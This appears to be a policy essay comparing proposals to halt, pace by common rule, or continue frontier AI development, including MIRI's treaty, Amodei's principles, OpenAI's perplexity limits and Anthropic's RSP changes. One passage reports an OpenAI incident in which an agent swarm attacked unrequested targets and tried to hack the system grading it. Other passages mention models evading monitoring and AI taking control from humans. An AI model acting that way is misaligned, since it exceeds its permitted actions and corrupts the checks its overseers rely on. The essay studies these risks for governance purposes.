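When no developer has a convincing safety argument, the companies have less to gain by attacking each other, because a developer that accuses another invites the same question about itself. A developer with the only convincing argument could advertise it to win customers, so it would have little reason to stop alongside its rivals. Companies that all lack one also need the same remedies, such as tests that models can't recognise, and can share the cost. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that keeping increasingly capable systems aligned is a challenge for the whole field. A joint halt may therefore be easier to agree on, although the companies could also use their common position to press for a weaker standard.

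The longer it takes to replace a failed safety argument, the more likely developers are to be without one at the same time. Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability level, where its existing argument fails, six months before its rival does. If each needs four months to find a convincing replacement, the leader has one two months before the rival's argument fails, so they never both have this reason to stop at once. If each needs a year, both lack a convincing argument for six months.

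### Developers that made no such announcement

xAI handled its biology results differently from the companies in the table. It reported in August 2025 that Grok 4 significantly exceeded human experts in biology, which it called its area of highest concern, but it relied on the world's weapons controls to keep the risk low. It put Grok 4's ability to carry out complete cyberattacks below that of a human professional. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it was assessing biological and similar weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

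Public evidence about Chinese developers is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison listed "None" for tests at some developers, including DeepSeek. That was more than a year ago, and a company can test its models without publishing the results. But a developer that never argued publicly that its models were too weak to do harm has no argument to withdraw when they become strong enough, so its models can become as dangerous as its rivals' without any announcement.

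Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, depend even more than the companies in the table on their models being unable to cause serious harm, even if they have never made that argument. As with stolen weights, the developers can't monitor other people's copies, and users can train away a model's refusals. If such a model becomes capable of serious harm, most of the arguments that OpenAI or Anthropic could use instead don't apply to it.

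Each of these developers also limits how much the others' caution can achieve. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* acknowledges that its protections work for society only if all relevant developers match them. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos without safeguards against misuse.

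## The case for stopping until safety can be shown

If every leading developer lost its safety argument at about the same time, all of them could stop until someone had a replacement. People who favour this think developers should have to show that AI won't cause a catastrophe, though they don't claim to have proved that it will.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could do irreversible harm.
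2. Nobody can show that this is unlikely.
3. Whoever creates a risk has the burden of showing that it is acceptable.
4. Development should therefore stop until someone has shown it.

Most dangers from AI are not irreversible in this sense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says humanity could probably survive even AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Scher and colleagues worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If such a system permanently took control from humans, nobody could correct the mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is too capable for humanity to recover from a failure. The argument for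 stopping is therefore weaker for a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking skills, unless that model also brings superintelligence closer.

For the second step, Scher and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. Asked to assume that AI comes to outperform humans at every task, 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These opinions can't establish that the risk is 10%, but the argument requires only that nobody can rule such a figure out. A model's goals come from training, which adjusts up to trillions of numbers whose workings people mostly can't read, and nobody can say with certainty how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) says he thinks nobody knows, even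 in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

Some advocates of a halt are much more pessimistic than the argument requires. *The Problem* (2024) gives the view of research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. They expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Scher and colleagues, at the same institute, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so readers can accept their argument without expecting catastrophe.

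The argument about the burden of proof is partly moral. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. Scher and colleagues compare AI development with industries such as nuclear power, which take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Because nuclear regulators do license reactors, the comparison supports a strict limit on risk rather than waiting for certainty.

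Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees with advocates of a halt about who bears the burden of proof. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Advocates of a halt would stop until someone shows that it is possible. When the evidence is unclear, as in Karnofsky's grey zone, development would continue under Amodei's rule but not under theirs.

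Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk from AI is not a matter of fixed odds, because it depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He may well be right, but developers can make good choices and still be unable to show how much those choices have lowered the risk.

The last step also assumes that stopping is less dangerous than going on. A halt has its own risks, and its proponents arguably have to justify those too. They answer that stopping by mistake would do far less harm than going on by mistake. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" next to those of underregulating it.

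### Three versions of the halt

The best-known version of this case is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety, they include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and political figures from the left and the right. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

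The statement is short enough for all these people to sign, but it does not specify who would enforce the ban or when a training run counts as developing superintelligence. A developer could train a model far stronger than today's and still claim to be complying. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should enforce a ban, and that they should act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

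Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owns a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the chips to a monitored facility.

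The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise make the limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years after the treaty began, a training run of 10²² operations could produce a model that would have needed 10²⁴ at the start. If states or groups tried to build superintelligence anyway, the responses MIRI lists range from trade restrictions and visa bans to targeted cyber or military strikes as a last resort.

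The AI Futures Project wants the United States to move first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The deal could be MIRI's treaty or the plan in the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down. Westover includes sabotage among the ways to slow China.

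| | What stops | Who stops it | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Among other conditions, a years-long record of solving alignment problems |
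| AI Futures plan | AI research and development, first in the United States | The American government and companies, then both countries by agreement | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely, or failed talks with a China determined to race |

The AI Futures plan is the least absolute of the three because it allows development to resume if talks fail. Its supporters would rather build AI without proof of safety than let China win a race it refuses to leave. They would therefore require proof of safety only while there is some prospect that others will accept the same requirement.

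### Why stop before the danger point

A developer could accept all four steps and still want to continue until its models are nearly dangerous, collecting the benefits in the meantime. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h would not solve the problem, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

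Westover thinks that waiting would be a mistake even if it were clear where the danger begins, because stopping AI development may take longer than expected. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes much more invasive monitoring. A model that can do AI research might also find training methods that need less computing power and so get around limits on chips. The longer governments wait, the more chips they have to find, and the more likely it is that some state has built a secret facility.

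Theft is another reason to stop early. Westover worries about stolen methods as well as stolen weights. A company that has almost built a dangerous model has worked out most of how to build it, and a thief could use that knowledge to finish the model even if the company never does. He concedes that this doesn't clearly justify stopping today, since it might be better to continue until AI can help secure the companies' systems and pause then. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason to put security in place first than to stop immediately.

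Westover also doubts that rivals would believe a company that promises to stop later. Stopping now would be more credible, because the company would lose money and market position that a bluffing company would be unwilling to give up. Early action would also leave time to negotiate, whereas a halt triggered by a test result could take everyone by surprise. To limit its losses, a company might make the pause conditional and resume if nobody follows, as Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

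### Lost benefits

Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long halt could mean that people who are ill now die before a cure arrives.

Advocates reply that a halt would leave existing AI in place. Scher and colleagues would also exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

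How much delay is worth accepting depends on the size of the risk. About 0.7% of people die each year, as Greenblatt noted. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption that strongly favours haste. If only people alive today count, eliminating a 10% chance of extinction would justify about 14 years of delay, and reducing it to 5% would justify about seven. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, both periods double. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt of decades, which would require a higher estimate of the risk, a more modest view of the benefits, or some concern for the later generations that extinction would prevent. Many of them would probably accept the higher risk estimate and the concern for later generations, but someone who accepts only the 10% figure has reason to want a shorter halt.

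A halt might also last longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives much of AI's progress and would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace finds this fear strange, and compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The length of earlier moratoria is better evidence than either writer's intuition.

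### Authoritarian rivals

Amodei's other objection is that a halt could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that this is a danger if the United States stops alone, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Without global enforcement, even a halt by both the United States and China would fail, probably when the next developer caught up a couple of years later. Their treaty is therefore meant to include every country. Inspectors would have physical access to chips, and the United States and China would each run their own checks on the other, so the treaty wouldn't rely on trust.

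The objection is more serious for the AI Futures plan, because America would stop before it had a deal. If the six-month estimate is right, negotiators would have about that long before the lead disappeared. Westover replies that the lead is larger than it looks, since much of China's progress comes from following American work and would slow if that work stopped. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, which a slowdown in research wouldn't remove. But he analyses a slowdown in which companies continue to deploy AI, so his conclusion gives less support to a complete halt.

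A deal could also reduce that American advantage. Scher and colleagues admit their treaty gives up the country's technological lead. They think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence first could gain power that nobody else can check. Under current conditions, they expect that power would go to between one and ten people.

### A sudden restart

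If the number of chips keeps growing during a halt, AI development can be much faster after the halt than before it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines this for the plan in *AI 2040*, under which progress in AI software pauses around 2030 while countries keep building computing capacity. Capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times faster. Each hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause could take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (roughly 600 times faster).

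The AI Futures Project's answer is to let each country destroy the other's computing capacity. As Forethought describes it, America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other could shut down its data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If China caught America cheating and followed through, both countries would lose their data centres. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might prefer to join the race, and even a few days' hesitation could be too long. Forethought leans towards freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly, although it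 agrees that the larger models in the AI Futures plan may be easier to keep safe.

MIRI's treaty would only partly solve the problem. Its members would track new chips and restrict research into better ones, but the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might therefore move quickly, whereas rebuilding the whole supply chain from nothing could take a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent a breakout.

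Someone who already expects an intelligence explosion to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. The objection matters far more to people who put the risk at 10% and expect gradual progress if there is no halt. The modest version of the argument is meant to persuade these people.

### Who decides that it is safe

None of the three versions has an agreed test for lifting the halt. The Future of Life Institute doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or what evidence should persuade them. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including agreement that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems, but leave the details open.

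The argument for a halt is partly why it would be hard to decide when to end one. If the hardest problems appear only in systems too powerful to test safely, years of success with weaker models can't show that researchers have solved them. Westover rejects safety-case gates partly because reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, but whoever decides to end a halt would have to do the same unless the science had improved. He wants researchers to use the time to develop a proper science of risk assessment. The AI Futures scenario also allows some progress during the delay, which would give them stronger systems to study.

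Scher and colleagues reply that nobody has to settle the length of a halt in advance, because leaders can shorten a long one if they learn it is unnecessary. Under their treaty, members would review the agreement every three years, but fundamental changes would need the consent of both the United States and China. According to MIRI, a country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

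## The case for slowing every developer by a common rule

Some people who share the fears behind calls for a halt would rather let development continue at a pace that safety work can match, under rules that bind every leading developer. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei adopted the phrase in September. The four biggest AI companies then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

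### Why slow down, and why now

Two developments persuaded Amodei. One was that AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He fears this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control what they build.

The other development was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident is good evidence that such misbehaviour happens, but the 6 to 12 months is only his forecast. He says milder cases have occurred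 at other companies, including his own.

Slowing down helps only if developers can use the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the day could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from studying their alignment. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

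A general pause would also supply that time, but Amodei calls it "infeasible and undesirable". He opposes any halt because of authoritarian rivals, lost benefits and his belief that developers can build AI safely. His plan makes most sense if today's models can teach researchers what they need to know about later ones. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems will appear only in much stronger systems, a year or two of study would achieve much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

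### Five principles for a law

In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if someone designs them badly. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

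1. Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as some banks have supervisors working on site.
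4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the last principle, a company couldn't train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026).

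These rules apply earlier in development than a product licence would. A law limited to public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests. Amodei also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance alone to shield a company from liability for harm.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model, but Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, because one company could put the public at risk by defecting. He also says some agreements among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

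### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The rule would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could keep using its older ones in the meantime.

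How much this slows a company depends on how much the new model would have sped up its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the next model takes 180 days with the old model. With the new model, the company could finish in 90 days if the pace doubled, or in 18 if it increased tenfold. During the wait, work continues at the old pace.

| Waiting period | Days to build the next model if the new one doubles the pace | Days if it multiplies the pace by ten |
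|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |
| 180 days | 180 | 180 |

A 90-day wait sets the company back 45 days if AI doubles the pace of research and 81 days if AI multiplies it by ten. The rule is attractive because it slows companies most when each model is a big jump on the last. But the table covers only one generation. Once the older models are fast enough to build a successor within 90 days, the wait holds the company back much less. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the one before.

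Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and Häggström finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would reach the level of AI he fears. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because work continues on the older models.

Westover wants a stricter rule of the same kind. As a stopgap, he suggests barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, which in the example would eliminate the new model's contribution. He would also consider banning the use of models made after January 2026 for this work, or cutting companies' spending on computing for AI research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

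### OpenAI's successive limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a common rule of their own in *People must remain in control of the future*. The rule would set limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

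Altman and Brockman would apply these limits even to a perfectly aligned AI, because people may not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism seems too harsh if someone independent decides when the safeguards are good enough, but fair if each developer decides for itself.

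Limiting capability requires a way to measure capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. If the probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until researchers had reached a stated milestone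 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has stayed useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) summarise four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, has no direct connection to tests that people can act on, misses progress made after pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit.

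Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was eager to collaborate and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his comparison of two OpenAI models in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

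Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model. If the limit covered only pretraining, companies would focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Progress outside pretraining seems substantial. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with similar perplexity. Their capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same does hold for them, particularly if a cap pushed companies to work harder on everything else.

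Larsen and colleagues prefer other rules but still think a cap would be good. They agree that developers could game it, because a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay under the cap. But they consider a cap harder to game than a safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

The two companies disagree less than it seems. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

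### How a safety-case gate would work

A waiting period or a cap slows safe and dangerous models alike. A safety-case gate is supposed to tell them apart, because a developer may not proceed until a reviewer accepts its safety case. Amodei doesn't set out a full gate, but one built largely from his proposals could work as follows:

1. The law specifies which models need approval, for example those that took more than a certain amount of computing to train, and at which stages: before training, before internal use and before release.
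2. The developer submits a safety case for the next stage.
3. A licensed reviewer, with access inside the company, checks the evidence and runs its own tests.
4. The reviewer accepts the case or lists its objections. If it objects, the developer stops until it can answer with new evidence, better safeguards or a narrower use.
5. After approval, the developer reports incidents, and the government can withdraw permission.

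The fourth step matters most in the gap. Under Amodei's November principles, the government could block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". In Karnofsky's grey zone, a regulator that had to prove danger might have to let the model through, while a reviewer who had to be convinced of safety would stop it. Amodei's June essay is closer to the reviewer's approach, since it proposes blocking models that fail to meet high standards of safety. A law would have to choose whether to allow or block models by default, and that choice would probably decide most of the difficult cases.

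### Would reviewers say no?

Westover expects gates to fail because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model. Reviewers would have to judge long, confusing documents without a settled method. He doubts that risk assessments would produce strong evidence of danger even where the danger was high, and companies would press hard to continue. So he predicts that reviewers would approve weak cases and companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

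He also has smaller objections. If nobody can write down what a good case looks like, regulators can favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies would also have less reason to release models or run tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public could know less about what the models can do. And a gate might hold models back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

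The best defence of gates accepts Westover's premise that nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model. An honest reviewer would then reject every such case, and the gate would become a halt until the science improves, which is close to what Westover wants. His main objection is therefore to how reviewers would behave under pressure. A law could help with that by barring developers from choosing or paying their own reviewers, requiring published verdicts, and making rejection the default when the evidence is unclear.

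There is some evidence that outsiders will say no, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February rating for automated research. But METR couldn't stop anything, so it faced much less pressure than a reviewer whose verdict might cost a company billions of dollars.

Westover's worries about stolen methods and stopping too late apply mainly to a rule that requires approval only for releases. A rule that also covered training and internal use would apply sooner, and reviewers could require protection against theft as a condition of approval, in line with Amodei's fifth principle.

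Even a lax review could do some good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models submitted are too dangerous to use, and that reviewers under pressure stop only half of them. Ten dangerous models would still get through, which is far too many, but without the review all 20 would. The benefit would disappear if approval made companies and governments so careless that each approved dangerous model became twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

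Westover's fear of false approval is therefore a good reason not to rely on a gate alone. Fixed rules such as a waiting period don't depend on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model is, so companies have fewer chances to argue past them. But a gate can respond to evidence about a particular model. Westover himself thinks risk assessment should help set the pace, though he wants fixed limits first.

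### Rules written by the companies they bind

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than an approval regime. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

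The objection is partly mistaken, because Amodei's framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up that adapts a small model wouldn't need embedded evaluators. The rules could still hurt new companies trying to reach the frontier, which are the competitors the leading companies have most reason to fear. Exempting small models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller systems that people can download and modify.

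Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but both want regulation as well. Liability is a poor deterrent for the worst outcomes because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue.

Other critics worry that the companies would make the rules too weak. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. Westover's official stamp is also a form of capture. These critics and Sacks, who fears rules that only the largest companies can afford, could both be right if a law required a lot of paperwork but rarely stopped a model.

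Rules that the companies support can still be good. The companies know more than anyone about what their models can do, and a company that wants to slow down has an honest reason to want its rivals bound too. But their support is a good reason to let other people set the thresholds and choose the reviewers.

### Slowing America while China continues

A rule for every American developer wouldn't bind Chinese ones. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In the example above, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days per generation when AI doubles the pace of research. Four generations of such waits would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed.

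Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. He would combine domestic rules with strong controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would block Chinese access to data centres abroad. He also wants better security for model weights and research secrets, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on a stronger model's outputs). Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Westover's point about China's reliance on American research also supports Amodei's argument.

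These measures can allow time for a slowdown, but they don't bind every developer to the same rule. Amodei proposes to do that by coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls in place. These aims conflict, because China's leaders would have to accept limits on their developers from a government openly trying to hold those developers back. They might reasonably ask for chips in return.

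Contact between the governments has so far been more modest. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn of an accident quickly but wouldn't slow AI development in either country. 凤凰网 covered the exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan as a technical disagreement over which numbers a speed limit should use. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Rival governments would find it easier to agree on that principle than on a limit for any particular model, which inspectors would have to verify in both countries.

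## The case for continuing because rivals would

Until a common rule binds all developers, each has to decide for itself whether to continue, knowing that its rivals may continue even if it stops. The relative-risk argument for continuing is that the total danger from AI depends on all developers, so if a careful one stops, less careful ones will lead development and the world may be no safer, or even less safe. On this view, a careful developer does not have to show that the risk from its own models is acceptable before going ahead.

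People who argue this way may mean one of two things. The first is that the developer adds little risk, because rivals' models would create nearly as much danger without it. To support this, the developer has to show that rivals' models are about as dangerous as its own and as easy to get. The second is that its presence does good, because it does safety research and has influence over policy that it would lose by falling behind. In that case it has to show that its research and influence reduce the danger by more than its models, and the pressure they put on competitors, increase it. Anthropic moved from the first claim towards the second as it rewrote its safety policy.

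### How Anthropic's promise changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It rejected the relative-risk argument, writing that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before invoking that exception.

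Anthropic widened the exception in the policy's second version. In a footnote to the May 2025 text, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

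Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company argued that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, leaving careful ones unable to do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for everyone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will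 strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets extra requirements for decisions that rely partly on the relative-risk argument. Under version 3.4, which dates from July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December, the company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on changes to the policy, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't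 set a level of risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to delay. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

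| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it can do so |
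| A competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise that applies if Anthropic is in the lead comes closest to the 2023 promise, but it has a time limit. If Anthropic were six months ahead, it would wait at most six months and could then proceed with no better safety argument than it had at the start.

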